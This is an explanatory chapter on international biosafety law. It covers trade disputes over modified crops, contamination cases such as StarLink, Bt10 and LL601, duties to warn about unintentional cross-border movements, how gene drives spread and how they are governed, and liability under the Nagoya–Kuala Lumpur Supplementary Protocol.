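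Governments outside the treaty sometimes wait for importing countries' approval too. In October 2020 Argentina approved HB4, a drought-tolerant wheat, on condition that Brazil, the biggest buyer of Argentine wheat, approved it as well. Brazil cleared HB4 flour in November 2021, and Argentina lifted the condition in May 2022. The Protocol did not apply to Brazil's decision because flour is not a living modified organism, but Argentina's condition gave Brazil an effective veto over commercial planting of HB4 in Argentina.

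Mexico used Article 24 to agree terms for its grain trade with Canada and the United States. In October 2003, a few weeks after the Protocol entered into force, the three countries agreed that invoices for modified grain would carry the words "may contain". Cargoes sold as unmodified did not need the words if at least 95 per cent of the grain was free of LMOs, a tolerance more than five times the EU's limit for food labels. The arrangement probably explains why Mexico insisted in Curitiba in 2006 that the new documentation rules should not apply to trade with non-Parties.

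### The WTO ruling on European approvals

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the EU had stopped approving modified crops. In September 2006 the panel in this dispute, *EC–Biotech*, found that the EU had operated an undeclared moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, which had caused undue delay. It also ruled against bans that six member states had kept on crops the EU had already approved, because none of the bans was based on a proper risk assessment.

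The EU had argued that the panel should interpret WTO law in the light of the Protocol. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must take account of other rules of international law that apply "between the parties". The panel took "the parties" to mean all WTO members. The three complainants had not ratified the Protocol, so the panel held that it did not have to take the Protocol into account. It accepted that a panel may consult other treaties to establish a word's ordinary meaning, but saw no need to do so here. It did not decide what should happen when every country in a dispute is a Party to the Protocol.

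On this reading, a treaty is excluded if even one WTO member has not joined it, and very few environmental treaties include every WTO member. A 2006 study for the UN's International Law Commission criticised the ruling for cutting trade law off from other treaties. The defence is that the United States had refused to accept the Protocol and should not be bound by it indirectly. This seems right as an objection to applying the Protocol against a non-Party, but it is weaker against using the Protocol to help interpret an ambiguous word.

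WTO law has its own precautionary rule, in Article 5.7 of its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. When scientific evidence is insufficient, a country may restrict imports provisionally, but it must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The Protocol's negotiators in Montreal considered a similar duty to review precautionary refusals but deleted it. A Kenyan refusal that stands for ten years without further research could therefore comply with the Protocol and still breach WTO law. The European bans failed the rule's first condition, that evidence be insufficient, because the EU's own scientists had already assessed the crops and the panel concluded that there was enough evidence for a full risk assessment.

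The EU did not appeal. It had resumed approvals in 2004, and it settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. The panel had not ruled against the EU's requirement for approval before sale, which remained in place. In 2015 the EU also gave its member states the power to ban the growing of modified crops on grounds such as land use or farm policy, without having to show a safety risk.

### Mexico's maize restrictions

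In February 2023 Mexico banned modified maize in tortillas and dough, and ordered its agencies to replace it gradually in other foods and in animal feed. The United States, whose largest export market for maize is Mexico, challenged both measures under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA). Mexico argued that they protected consumers' health, native maize and Indigenous communities.

Of the three USMCA countries, only Mexico was a party to the Protocol. The agreement lists seven environmental treaties whose obligations can prevail over its own in a conflict, and the Protocol is not one of them.

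On 20 December 2024, the panel upheld all seven US claims, mainly because Mexico had not based the restrictions on a risk assessment that met international standards, or on scientific principles. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested addressing them through a proper risk assessment. The ruling therefore left room for a better-supported restriction, though Mexico would have had to produce evidence about maize that people had eaten for more than two decades.

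Mexico withdrew the measures in February 2025. The following month it amended its constitution to ban the planting of modified maize, a restriction the panel had not examined. The ban fits the Protocol's concern with biodiversity better than the tortilla rule did, because modified maize can cross with native maize, such as that grown in Oaxaca, only if it is growing nearby.

### Whether market power makes up for absence

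Those who think that non-membership cripples the Protocol can point to three problems. A government that relies on the Protocol against a non-Party may find that the tribunal judges it by trade law alone. Exporting states outside the treaty have no duty under it to help when something goes wrong, which is a serious gap when unapproved crops from the United States turn up in other countries' food. And the countries that stayed out include some of those with the most experience of modified crops, so their records would be the most useful on the Protocol's Clearing-House.

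The opposing argument is that exporters need customers. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat for the United States and Canada after buyers, notably in Japan and Europe, said they did not want it. Those buyers needed neither a treaty nor a risk assessment to refuse it. A Japanese miller can turn down modified wheat for any reason, but trade agreements would require the Japanese government to defend a ban. Mexico's experience also suggests that being a large customer does not protect a government's restrictions from a trade panel.

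Market power is least useful to the countries that the preamble singles out for their limited means. A seed company will seek approval in Japan before a launch because a rejected cargo would be expensive, but it has little reason to file in a country that buys a few thousand tonnes and has no working regulator. In 2002 Zambia refused American maize sent as food aid during a regional food crisis. Like any state, it was entitled to refuse, but a hungry country risks far more by turning away grain than a rich one does.

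American membership would give such countries notices, files that the law requires to be accurate, and someone to turn to when a shipment is illegal. Brazil's experience suggests it would change the bulk grain trade much less. Pomerance reported the Miami Group's prediction that developing countries would become exporters of modified crops and that their interests would shift. Brazil did, and although it is a Party, its soybeans can travel under the same "may contain" label as American ones.

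## How did unapproved crops spread through trade?

Seeking foreign approval before launching a crop protects importers only from crops that the company knows it is selling. Three times between 2000 and 2006, investigators found that American grain or food contained modified crops that no regulator had approved for the way people were using them.

### StarLink maize, 2000

American farmers grew StarLink, an insect-resistant maize, from 1998 to 2000. Its developer, AgrEvo, became part of Aventis CropScience. The plant made Cry9C, a bacterial protein that kills caterpillars. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved StarLink only for domestic animal feed and industrial uses such as fuel. The EPA did not approve it for human food because Cry9C withstood heat and broke down slowly in simulated stomach fluid, as some food allergens do, according to the agency's *White Paper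 Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008). The agency found no other risk to health or the environment.

The approval depended on keeping StarLink separate from other yellow maize, which looks the same, from the field onward. The review *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming* reports that Aventis had to make sure its growers did this, and that officials later blamed it for failing to. Farmers planted about 350,000 acres of StarLink in 2000, 0.43 per cent of US maize, and local silos and mills mixed some of that harvest with other maize.

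Campaigners first found StarLink maize in September 2000, when a laboratory testing shop-bought taco shells for a coalition called Genetically Engineered Food Alert detected the Cry9C gene. Kraft, which sold the shells, recalled them within days. Japan and South Korea, both large buyers of American maize, soon found StarLink in imports. There is no reliable count of the countries it reached. Researchers later reported it in Saudi Arabia, but the University of Hawaii advises caution about that finding because unmodified soil also contains Cry9C.

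Japan agreed with the US government on tests before shipment, and both Asian countries bought more maize elsewhere for a time. In the United States, Aventis gave up its registration in October 2000 and began removing StarLink from the food supply. Mills and grain handlers eventually ran more than four million tests on over four billion bushels. The US Food and Drug Administration did not withdraw its advice to test until April 2008, according to its notice alongside EPA (2008), although farmers had last planted the crop in 2000.

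The recall cost Aventis an estimated 500 million dollars, according to the same review. The economists Schmitz, Schmitz and Moss estimated that farmers lost between 26 and 288 million dollars in revenue in the 2000–01 season. Carter and Smith compared maize prices with those of sorghum, a close substitute, and concluded in 2007 that StarLink had lowered the US maize price by 6.8 per cent for at least a year. On a crop worth about 18 billion dollars, that implies a loss of more than a billion, though farmers who fed the maize to their own animals would not have lost money from the lower price. In 2003 Aventis and a seed company agreed to pay 110 million dollars to farmers who had not grown StarLink.

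### Bt10 maize, 2005

Bt10 was an insect-resistant maize that Syngenta had developed but no country had approved. The company confused it with Bt11, an approved maize that makes the same insecticidal protein, and sold it as Bt11 between 2001 and 2004. The people handling the seed believed it was legal, so it could spread without anyone breaking a segregation rule. Farmers planted roughly 15,000 hectares of it over those four seasons.

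Syngenta discovered the mistake itself, using DNA tests, and told US authorities in December 2004. The public learned of it from the journal *Nature* on 22 March 2005. According to a European Commission statement carried in Times Higher Education's *Bt10* (2005), US authorities first notified the Commission that same day. For about three months after US authorities learned of the mistake, importers had therefore been buying American maize without knowing about it.

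Syngenta and the US authorities first estimated that about 1,000 tonnes of Bt10 food and feed might have entered the EU since 2001, along with up to 10 kilograms of seed sent to Spain and France for research (Times Higher Education, *Commission seeks clarification on Bt10 from US authorities and Syngenta*, 2005). Japan reported a much larger figure, 42,000 tonnes, in a survey by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that Atici (2014) analysed in *Low Levels of Genetically Modified Crops in International Food and Feed Trade*. The two figures probably measure different things, as the European one seems to estimate the Bt10 itself, while the Japanese one may count whole cargoes that contained traces. Canada reported 86 acres' worth, which the developer destroyed.

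Japan shipped back the maize that tested positive and then accepted new cargoes only with a certificate or after its own tests. The EU adopted emergency measures on 18 April 2005 requiring proof that American maize gluten feed and brewers' grain were free of Bt10. It lifted them almost two years later. AJOT's *EU lifts special controls for US corn* quotes the Commission as saying that the last American detection was in early November 2005.

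The penalties were small. US authorities fined Syngenta 375,000 dollars in 2005, and the EPA imposed a further 1.5 million dollar penalty in 2006. These sums exclude the costs of testing and rejected cargoes.

### LL601 rice, 2006

LL601 was a rice that tolerated the herbicide glufosinate. According to a legal brief on the University of Illinois site farmdoc, Aventis began field trials in Puerto Rico in December 1998 and continued them in four southern states. Aventis never sought approval to sell LL601, though it obtained approval for two nearly identical lines. Bayer acquired LL601 when it bought Aventis CropScience.

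LL601, a modified rice, got into Cheniere, a conventional long-grain variety. Riceland, a farmers' cooperative and large rice miller, found traces of modified DNA in January 2006. Bayer reported LL601 to the US Department of Agriculture at the end of July, and the department told the public on 18 August.

Federal investigators then spent more than 8,500 hours on the case and visited over 45 sites. They tested 57 rice varieties and, as ISAAA's *USDA Concludes GM Rice Investigation* reports, found LL601 only in Cheniere. They learned that researchers had planted the two close together between 1998 and 2001, but could not establish how the modified rice got into Cheniere. The USDA took no enforcement action against Bayer because it lacked evidence.

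By July 2007, Greenpeace (2007) had listed 30 countries with confirmed finds of Bayer's unapproved rice, among them Ghana, Kuwait, Mexico and most of western Europe. The list includes the United States itself and covers all of Bayer's unapproved rice, so LL601 alone may have reached fewer countries. It also includes Canada, whose government told FAO it had found none there.

From 23 August 2006, the EU required proof that American long-grain rice was free of LL601. Dutch companies held shipments until tests came back negative. In the Philippines, the National Food Authority recalled suspect rice after a report from Greenpeace. The US government approved LL601 in November 2006, three months after announcing the escape, but importing countries did not have to accept it.

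American rice futures fell by nearly 14 per cent, according to farmdoc daily's *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination*. In their complaint, growers claimed losses of about 150 million dollars within four days. The litigation eventually involved more than 11,000 parties, and farmers won six jury trials before the settlement. Bayer CropScience (2011) announced in July that it would pay up to 750 million dollars to those who grew American long-grain rice between 2006 and 2010, provided that growers with at least 85 per cent of the acreage joined. The deal did not cover millers and exporters, and an Arkansas jury had already awarded Riceland about 137 million dollars, most of it punitive damages.

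In 2007, an economist working for Greenpeace estimated the worldwide cost at between 741 million and 1.285 billion dollars. The growers' settlement alone was more than the low end of that range, although a settlement reflects legal risk as well as actual losses.

### Seed, pollen and saved grain

Mixing after harvest caused most of the contamination in the StarLink case. Maize pollen also blows between fields, and a kernel it fertilises carries the new gene that same season, so some neighbouring farmers harvested StarLink genes without planting them. The third route was seed. Companies found Cry9C in other maize seed, and the industry had to test the seed it sold for the 2001 season.

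Bt10, an unapproved maize, spread because of an error in the breeding stock. Farmers sowed it from bags labelled as the intended variety, and any spread by pollen would have been in addition to this.

Nobody knows how LL601 got into commercial rice. Rice mostly pollinates itself, so crossing is rare, but it can't be ruled out because the plots were close together. In 2007 a second Bayer rice, LL604, turned up in another variety, Clearfield 131. Official findings carried by SeedQuest described direct cross-pollination as unlikely in that case, because the two had grown at the same Louisiana research station at different times. That makes stray seed a plausible explanation for LL601 as well. A few seeds were enough by either route, because the proportion of modified seed in a breeder's stock stays about the same as growers multiply it. Even if only one seed in 10,000 is modified, a trace from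 a research plot ends up in shiploads.

Replanting saved grain probably mattered little in the maize cases, because American farmers buy new hybrid seed every year. It may have prolonged the presence of LL601, since rice farmers can replant their harvest, but nobody has measured this. It better explains why Triffid, a modified flax, persisted, because Canadian flax growers commonly sow their own seed. Canada withdrew Triffid from sale in 2001, and European laboratories found it in imports in 2009.

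### How often it happens

FAO's survey of governments is the best official count. It covered accidental traces of crops that at least one country had approved for food (like Triffid) and of crops that none had (like Bt10). According to UN News' *Steady increase in incidents of genetically modified crops found in traded food*, 75 countries took part and reported 198 incidents between 2002 and 2012, 138 of them from 2009 onwards. Atici's analysis covers the 64 replies that arrived on time, and 24 of those countries had found such traces in the previous ten years. Linseed, the seed of flax, had the most incidents, with 55, most of them apparently Triffid. Shipments with such traces came most often from the United States, China and Canada.

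The figures reflect who tests as much as who receives modified grain. Germany alone listed about 120 incidents, roughly three-fifths of the total. Iran reported that millions of tonnes of maize and soybeans from Argentina and Brazil had contained modified grain between 2005 and 2012. Graduate students and random checks by research institutes had detected it, and the government had taken no action. Only a third of respondents said their reference laboratory could detect or measure modified organisms according to international guidelines. The FAO officer in charge said that more testing seemed to find more incidents, and that the numbers were small compared with the millions of tonnes traded every day.

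Greenpeace and GeneWatch, a British campaign group, kept a separate register. *The GM Contamination Register (2014)* counts 396 incidents in 63 countries from 1997 to 2013. This total is not directly comparable with FAO's, because the register covers more years and treats repeated finds of one modified line in the same country and year as a single incident.

The most expensive later case involved Viptera, an insect-resistant maize that was legal in the United States. Syngenta sold it to American farmers before China had approved it. China turned away 908,800 tonnes of American maize between November 2013 and March 2014, according to GMO Journal's *GMO Crops Disrupt Trade* (2014). China approved Viptera in December 2014. Syngenta later agreed to pay about 1.5 billion dollars to settle American claims, twice the amount of Bayer's rice settlement.

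### Health effects and trade losses

Nobody has shown that any of the three crops made anyone ill, though the evidence differs from case to case. StarLink raised a specific concern about allergies. In 2000 an expert panel advising EPA found a "medium likelihood" that its Cry9C protein was a potential allergen, but thought American food contained too little of it to make reactions probable. Some people reported symptoms after eating maize products, but the panel agreed with government scientists that the data were inconclusive. It also could not identify a dose below which the protein was certainly harmless. According to the EPA paper, no report between 2001 and 2007 reliably linked Cry9C to an allergic reaction.

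The European Food Safety Authority thought Bt10 was unlikely to pose a safety problem because its new proteins were identical to those in Bt11, but it could not independently check Syngenta's information or carry out a full risk assessment. Bt10 also carried a gene for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin, which Syngenta admitted only after the first disclosure. The case for LL601's safety rests mainly on its similarity to approved lines, and the Associated Press reported in 2011 that no one had linked the rice to health problems.

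The trade losses had little to do with how serious the health doubts were. StarLink raised the most serious health question, but the known payments over LL601 were larger. A likely reason is that the United States exports about half its rice, and European shops were selling it directly to people who did not want modified food. Bt10 turned up in smaller amounts, mainly in animal feed.

Exporters often blame zero tolerance for the damage, and much of the loss would not have occurred if European law had allowed a trace of LL601 rice. But the US government did not penalize Bayer, so the lost sales and the lawsuits that followed were the main thing that made careless field trials expensive.

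### What the Protocol would have changed

The Protocol came into force after StarLink appeared but before Bt10 and LL601 were discovered, and the United States had not joined it. Even if the country had been a Party throughout, the treaty would probably not have prevented any of the three escapes.

The Protocol might have helped most with StarLink. Under its 15-day notice rule for food and feed crops, Japan could have learned in 1998 that this feed-only maize was on the market. But EPA had restricted StarLink to domestic feed and industrial use, so the US government could have argued that no exports were expected and no notice was due.

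Neither the notice rule nor the 2006 rules on shipping documents would have covered Bt10 and LL601, since no government had approved them for sale. Prior consent would not have helped either. Syngenta thought the seed it sent to Spain and France was Bt11, so a notification would have described it as Bt11.

American membership would have made more difference after discovery. Importing Parties could have used Article 25 against illegal cargoes, and they would have had a stronger basis for demanding information. But the Protocol sets no general deadline for reporting an unapproved crop in the grain supply, and its emergency notice rule covers only releases likely to do significant harm to biodiversity. None of these releases clearly met that condition. Membership also would not have guaranteed importers a test for the crop. The treaty's later liability rules would not have compensated the rice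 farmers, because those rules cover damage to biodiversity, not lost sales.

Importers protected themselves with domestic law and laboratories. Japan, for example, could test cargoes and send them back. A country with neither had to rely on what companies, campaigners or richer importers chose to publish, and joining the Protocol would not have given it a laboratory.

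## What must a state do when an organism crosses a border by itself?

StarLink, Bt10 and LL601 reached other countries because people shipped them. Pollen, insects and fish can cross a border without help, leaving no exporter to send a notification and no cargo to stop. Article 16(3) of the Protocol requires each Party to take appropriate measures to prevent such unintentional movements of LMOs, and Article 17 requires it to warn other countries when one happens or may happen and is likely to cause serious harm.

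### The duty to warn

Suppose a storm breaks the pens of a fish farm on the Ugandan shore of Lake Victoria, which Uganda shares with Kenya and Tanzania, and modified tilapia escape. Under Article 17, Uganda must warn both countries as soon as it knows of the escape if the fish have crossed or may cross into their waters and are likely to have "significant adverse effects" on biodiversity there, taking human health into account. Uganda must also inform the Biosafety Clearing-House and, where appropriate, relevant international organisations, such as the body that manages the lake's fisheries.

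Article 17 requires Parties to notify affected "States", not only other Parties, so Mexico would have to warn the United States, which has not joined the Protocol, about a dangerous modified insect near their border.

The notice should give the estimated quantity and traits of the organism, the date and circumstances of the release, the organism's use in its home country, any known risks and ways to manage them, and a contact point. The Protocol uses "should" for these details, whereas a notification for a seed import *must* contain everything on the Protocol's list. The looser wording makes sense in an emergency, because a government that waited for complete data would warn its neighbours too late.

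Uganda would also have to consult Kenya and Tanzania immediately, so that they could choose a response, including emergency measures. Article 17 does not require Uganda to recapture the fish, follow its neighbours' advice or pay for their nets.

### What the threshold leaves out

Article 17 requires a warning when a release *may* lead to a crossing, but only if the harm is *likely* and *significant*. If scientists thought the escaped tilapia had a 5 per cent chance of wiping out a native species, Uganda could argue that the harm was not likely and that it owed no warning. Articles 10 and 11 contain precautionary wording that lets a country refuse an import on incomplete evidence, but Article 17 has no such wording. Kenya could reply that Article 1 places the whole Protocol under the precautionary approach, but that is a weak basis for a specific duty.

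The threshold also leaves out purely economic harm. A farmer may lose an organic certificate because modified pollen blew in from abroad, even if the pollen has no effect on biodiversity.

The government where the release occurred makes the first judgement about harm to another country's territory. Ugandan officials may know little about the Tanzanian shore, and they have reasons not to investigate thoroughly. A warning can frighten buyers, embarrass the regulator who approved the farm and give the neighbouring country evidence for a claim.

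Governments appear to have sent few notices under Article 17, probably in large part because of its wording. The duty to notify applies only when a government knows of a release, and a country that does not monitor its fields and rivers seldom finds out. Most modified organisms in commercial use are crops such as maize and soybeans, which survive poorly without farmers. The low number of notices could therefore mean that very few dangerous crossings occur, or equally that governments miss them or do not report them.

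### Prevention and the 2016 definition

The Protocol does not define "unintentional transboundary movement". In 2016 the Meeting of the Parties adopted an operational definition, which covers any LMO that has inadvertently crossed the borders of the Party where it was released. Under this definition, Article 17 applies only if significant adverse effects are likely in the affected countries.

That addition concerns only Article 17. The duty of prevention in Article 16(3) has no threshold of harm, so a Party must take appropriate measures even against crossings that it would never have to report. The Centre for International Law's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) gives the example of a risk assessment before an organism's first release. Since the aim is to prevent crossings, that assessment ought to consider where the organism might go, including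 across the border. But each government has wide discretion over which measures are "appropriate", and Article 16(3) does not require it to show its assessment to the neighbours or wait for their comments.

It is also unclear whether "inadvertently" covers mistakes in trade. If a company knowingly ships seed but mistakes one modification for another, as Syngenta did with Bt10, it intends the shipment but not the movement of that modification. The better reading is probably that the modified organism crossed inadvertently, because an emergency warning is most useful when nobody knew which modification the seed carried.

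### Fluorescent fish in Brazilian streams

Zebrafish are small striped fish from South Asia. In the late 1990s, researchers in Singapore gave them genes for fluorescent proteins from jellyfish and corals, hoping to make fish that would reveal polluted water. The pet trade then began selling the modified fish. Fish farms in south-eastern Brazil bred them too, although Brazil has never approved them and has banned their sale.

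Around 2014, the Brazilian biologist André Magalhães noticed fluorescent zebrafish in streams of the Paraíba do Sul river basin, near a large cluster of ornamental fish farms. He and his colleagues reported in 2022 that the red and green fish were breeding there all year round and eating native insects and algae. The fish probably escaped from farm ponds into the streams beside them.

The study shows that a modified animal can establish itself outside captivity. It does not show that the fish have reduced any native species, though Magalhães and his colleagues feared competition for food. Fluorescent zebrafish have also escaped near farms in Florida, but local predators seem to have kept them from establishing themselves there. Small headwater streams in Brazil have fewer large predators.

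Brazil probably had no duty to warn anyone. The Paraíba do Sul flows to the Atlantic entirely within Brazil, so these freshwater fish cannot swim to another country. They could have crossed a border if the farms had been on a tributary of the Paraná, which flows on to Paraguay and Argentina. Even then, the government could have argued that nobody had demonstrated likely and significant harm.

### How a gene drive spreads

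An escaped fish crosses a border against its owner's wishes, but the developer of an engineered gene drive may want the modified gene to spread through the whole wild population, wherever that population lives.

Animals such as mosquitoes carry two copies of most chromosomes and pass on one of each pair, so a gene on only one copy reaches half the offspring. A common type of engineered gene drive reaches more of them by copying itself onto the other chromosome. It contains the instructions for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which cuts the other chromosome at the matching place in the cells that make eggs and sperm. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so the offspring inherits it whichever one it receives.

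The copying sometimes fails. Let *c* be the proportion of cases in which it works. A mosquito with one copy then passes the drive to a proportion (1 + *c*)/2 of its offspring, which is 95 per cent if *c* is 0.9. Now let *q* be the drive's frequency, meaning the share of chromosomes in the population that carry it at that place. If the insects mate at random, a share *q*² of them have two copies and 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one. The frequency in the next generation is

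*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) × (1 + *c*)/2 = *q* + *cq*(1 − *q*).

The second term is the drive's gain. An ordinary gene has *c* = 0, so its frequency changes only by chance or because it helps or harms the animal. A drive that has *c* = 0.9 and does not harm its carriers rises in one generation from 1 per cent to 1% + 0.9 × 1% × 99%, or about 1.9 per cent. The later generations are as follows.

| Generation | Gene drive | Ordinary neutral gene |
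|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.9% | about 1% |
| 3 | 6.7% | about 1% |
| 5 | 21.9% | about 1% |
| 6 | 37.3% | about 1% |
| 7 | 58.4% | about 1% |
| 8 | 80.2% | about 1% |
| 10 | 99.2% | about 1% |

The drive's frequency passes 50 per cent in the seventh generation, when about 83 per cent of the insects have at least one copy. For a mosquito that breeds about once a month, ten generations take less than a year.

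Border controls can do little about the spread of this gene drive. While the drive is rare, its frequency multiplies by almost 1.9 each generation, so a starting frequency ten times lower delays its spread by only three or four generations. A handful of insects blown across a border might die without offspring, but if the drive becomes established, the number that first arrived makes little difference.

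A drive can also spread while it harms the animals that carry it. If insects with one copy left 40 per cent fewer offspring, the drive would still grow by a factor of 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14 per generation while rare. An ordinary gene with the same effect would shrink by 40 per cent per generation. Developers depend on this property to reduce mosquito populations. In 2018, Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London reported a drive that makes female malaria mosquitoes sterile if they inherit two copies. It reached every insect in their laboratory cages within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations then collapsed.

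Wild populations may behave differently. When a cell repairs the drive's cut by joining the loose ends, the target sequence can change so that the enzyme no longer recognises it. If the drive harms the insects, natural selection favours the resistant ones. Distance and dry seasons also slow the spread. Nobody has tested these effects in the field, though Target Malaria hopes to begin trials in an African country by 2030, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*.

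### Whether a planned crossing is unintentional

Suppose Uganda approves a gene drive against malaria mosquitoes, which also live in Kenya, and everyone involved knows the drive will probably spread there. Kenya can invoke the prior consent procedure if the crossing counts as intentional, but it gets at most a warning if the crossing counts as unintentional.

Kenya's best argument is that a crossing is not inadvertent if the developers planned for it and perhaps wanted it. Uganda can answer that expecting a crossing is different from intending it, and that the consent procedure assumes an exporter who arranges for the organism to travel, which no one does for a mosquito that flies across a border. Uganda's argument fits the procedure better, but it is weaker if the project's own plans rely on the gene drive spreading across the region.

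Kenya might not receive a warning even if the crossing were classed as unintentional. Uganda would have to warn it only if significant harm was likely, and Uganda would presumably have approved the release only after an assessment found the risks acceptable. The duty to warn would therefore arise only if Uganda came to doubt its own decision.

General international law gives Kenya somewhat more. In a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial activity that risks significant harm across a border. In 2015, in a case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court added that if the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the country at risk. This duty does not give that country a veto. In 1957 an arbitral tribunal held that France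 had to take Spain's interests into account before diverting water from Lake Lanoux, but did not need Spain's agreement.

### National decisions, regional approval or a moratorium

Those who want decisions to remain national begin with the harm malaria does. UA.News cites World Health Organization figures of 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with Africa bearing the greatest burden. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's public health agency, wants countries to assess the evidence independently, own the data and make the final decision. He also asks who would be liable for harm, who would monitor a release and whether anyone could stop it. A refusal by a distant government with no malaria has little moral weight for a country that suffers from the disease.

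But one country's decision on a gene drive can affect others. If Uganda releases a drive that Kenya would have refused, Uganda has in effect decided for both. If Kenya could block the release, it would instead be deciding for Ugandans, who could not use the drive on their own mosquitoes. A mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken release, because Kenya can change its mind the next year, whereas nobody has shown that a drive can be recalled from the wild. But a mistaken refusal also does permanent harm, because people will die of malaria in the meantime.

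Regional approval would let the affected countries decide jointly, but choosing a voting rule is difficult. If every country must agree, any one of them can block approval. Ten countries that were each 90 per cent likely to agree, independently of one another, would all agree only 35 per cent of the time, though the real odds could be better because neighbours influence one another. If a majority is enough, an outvoted country receives an organism that it refused.

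The Protocol offers a poor legal basis for a regional scheme. Article 14 allows regional agreements on *intentional* movements, so it would cover an agreement on a gene drive's natural spread only if the crossing counted as intentional. Neighbouring states could still make a separate treaty, and those in West Africa could build on their existing regional biosafety regulation. For now, African regulators are mostly comparing methods. According to UA.News, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra in May 2026 to discuss how to regulate genetic control of pests and disease carriers.

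Some developers are working on gene drives that would fade after a set number of generations, or spread only if a large share of the population carried them at the start. If these worked reliably, a country could release one with much less effect on its neighbours, and the case for requiring their consent would weaken. But a mosquito population that straddles a border would still be a shared problem.

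Supporters of a moratorium doubt that any government should decide yet. Ali Tapsoba represents a coalition that monitors biotechnology in Burkina Faso, where the government has ended Target Malaria's project. He argues that reducing mosquito populations could have unpredictable effects on the environment. But researchers quoted in Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* feared that a moratorium would hamper research, scare away funders and prevent field tests. The case for a moratorium depends largely on whether it would cover small trials. Banning them would prevent researchers from collecting the field data whose absence justifies the moratorium, but the organisms in a small trial may spread beyond its site.

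### What governments have decided so far

Countries have debated gene drives mainly under the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose members include Argentina, Australia and Canada. In Cancún in December 2016, some countries supported a moratorium, but the final agreement only urged caution in field tests. That decision, *Synthetic biology*, extended earlier precautionary advice on synthetic biology to "some living modified organisms containing gene drives".

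The Conference of the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity went further in November 2018. Its decision 14/19, *Synthetic biology*, calls on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, only when scientists have carried out sound risk assessments case by case and measures to manage the risks are in place. Where appropriate, the Indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect must also have been asked for their consent or have given it.

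These conditions do not mention neighbouring governments, so a village near the release site might have a say while the country across the river had none. The phrase "sought or obtained" is also weak, because a project that was refused consent could still claim to have sought it. The decision "calls upon" governments to act, which does not bind them. Non-binding language can still have an effect. In 2000 the same body recommended that countries not approve field tests of crops engineered to produce sterile seed until there was enough scientific data, and no company has ever sold such a crop.

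The dispute then moved to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups. At its congress in October 2025, members rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a policy on synthetic biology, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition that promotes such research, welcomed the policy in its *IUCN WCC 2025 Outcome Statement* (2025) but conceded that it was "not a blanket endorsement of synthetic biology". IUCN votes do not bind states, but governments often rely on its conservation advice.

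Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, attention had partly shifted from permission to capacity. In Decision 16/21 (2024), the parties asked for a draft action plan on training and access to technology. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* reports that delegates who discussed the plan in Nairobi in August 2026 disagreed about precaution and governance, though many defended case-by-case assessment. Third World Network, on the opposite side of the debate, also reported that major differences remained. The draft the delegates sent on, the Convention's *Synthetic biology* (2026), still had "adopts" and "takes note" as alternatives in its first paragraph.

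The Conference adopted a decision on synthetic biology in Yerevan that October, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Since the preparatory talks centred on the action plan, the decision probably did not settle whether one country needs another's consent before it releases a gene drive. Self-spreading vaccines for wildlife, which would pass from one animal to the next, could raise the same question when the animals cross a border. Third World Network reports that the Convention's experts had assessed these vaccines before the 2024 conference.

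## Who pays when a modified organism does damage?

When a living modified organism (LMO) escapes across a border, Article 17 may require a government to warn its neighbours, but it does not determine who pays for the damage. Under the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, each Party must require whoever controls a harmful LMO to repair the damage to biodiversity or reimburse the authority that repairs it. People who fall ill or lose income still depend on their own country's ordinary law.

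### Why an answer took until 2010

Many developing countries, especially in Africa, wanted the Cartagena Protocol itself to make someone liable for damage. Most exporters and industrialised countries resisted. Article 27 postponed the decision by requiring the Parties to start work at their first meeting on international rules for liability and redress, and to try to finish within four years.

The Parties held that meeting in 2004 and set up a working group of legal and technical experts. About 215 delegates attended the group's fifth session in March 2008, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–19 March 2008* (2008). By then the four years had run out, and the Parties still had no agreed text.

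Governments disagreed mainly about what kind of law to write. Many developing countries wanted an international civil liability regime, under which anyone harmed by a living modified organism could sue for compensation, with common rules on who was liable and whether the victim had to prove fault. Others preferred an administrative approach, in which a public authority orders the person responsible to deal with the damage without a court having to act first. The EU had adopted such a system for environmental damage in 2004. In Bonn in May 2008, the Parties agreed to negotiate binding administrative rules with a single provision on civil liability.

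The administrative approach suits wild species, since nobody can easily sue for the loss of a wild fish that nobody owns. Treaties on civil liability for environmental harm also had a poor record. The Council of Europe's 1993 Lugano Convention, for example, never entered into force. But the countries that wanted a civil regime made a substantial concession, because a farmer with a claim against a foreign seed company gained no common standard of liability and no easier way to enforce a judgment abroad.

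Negotiators were still discussing financial security and the "products" of LMOs in the week before adoption, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Parties adopted the Supplementary Protocol on 15 October 2010 in Nagoya, Japan. It is also named after Kuala Lumpur, which hosted several negotiating sessions.

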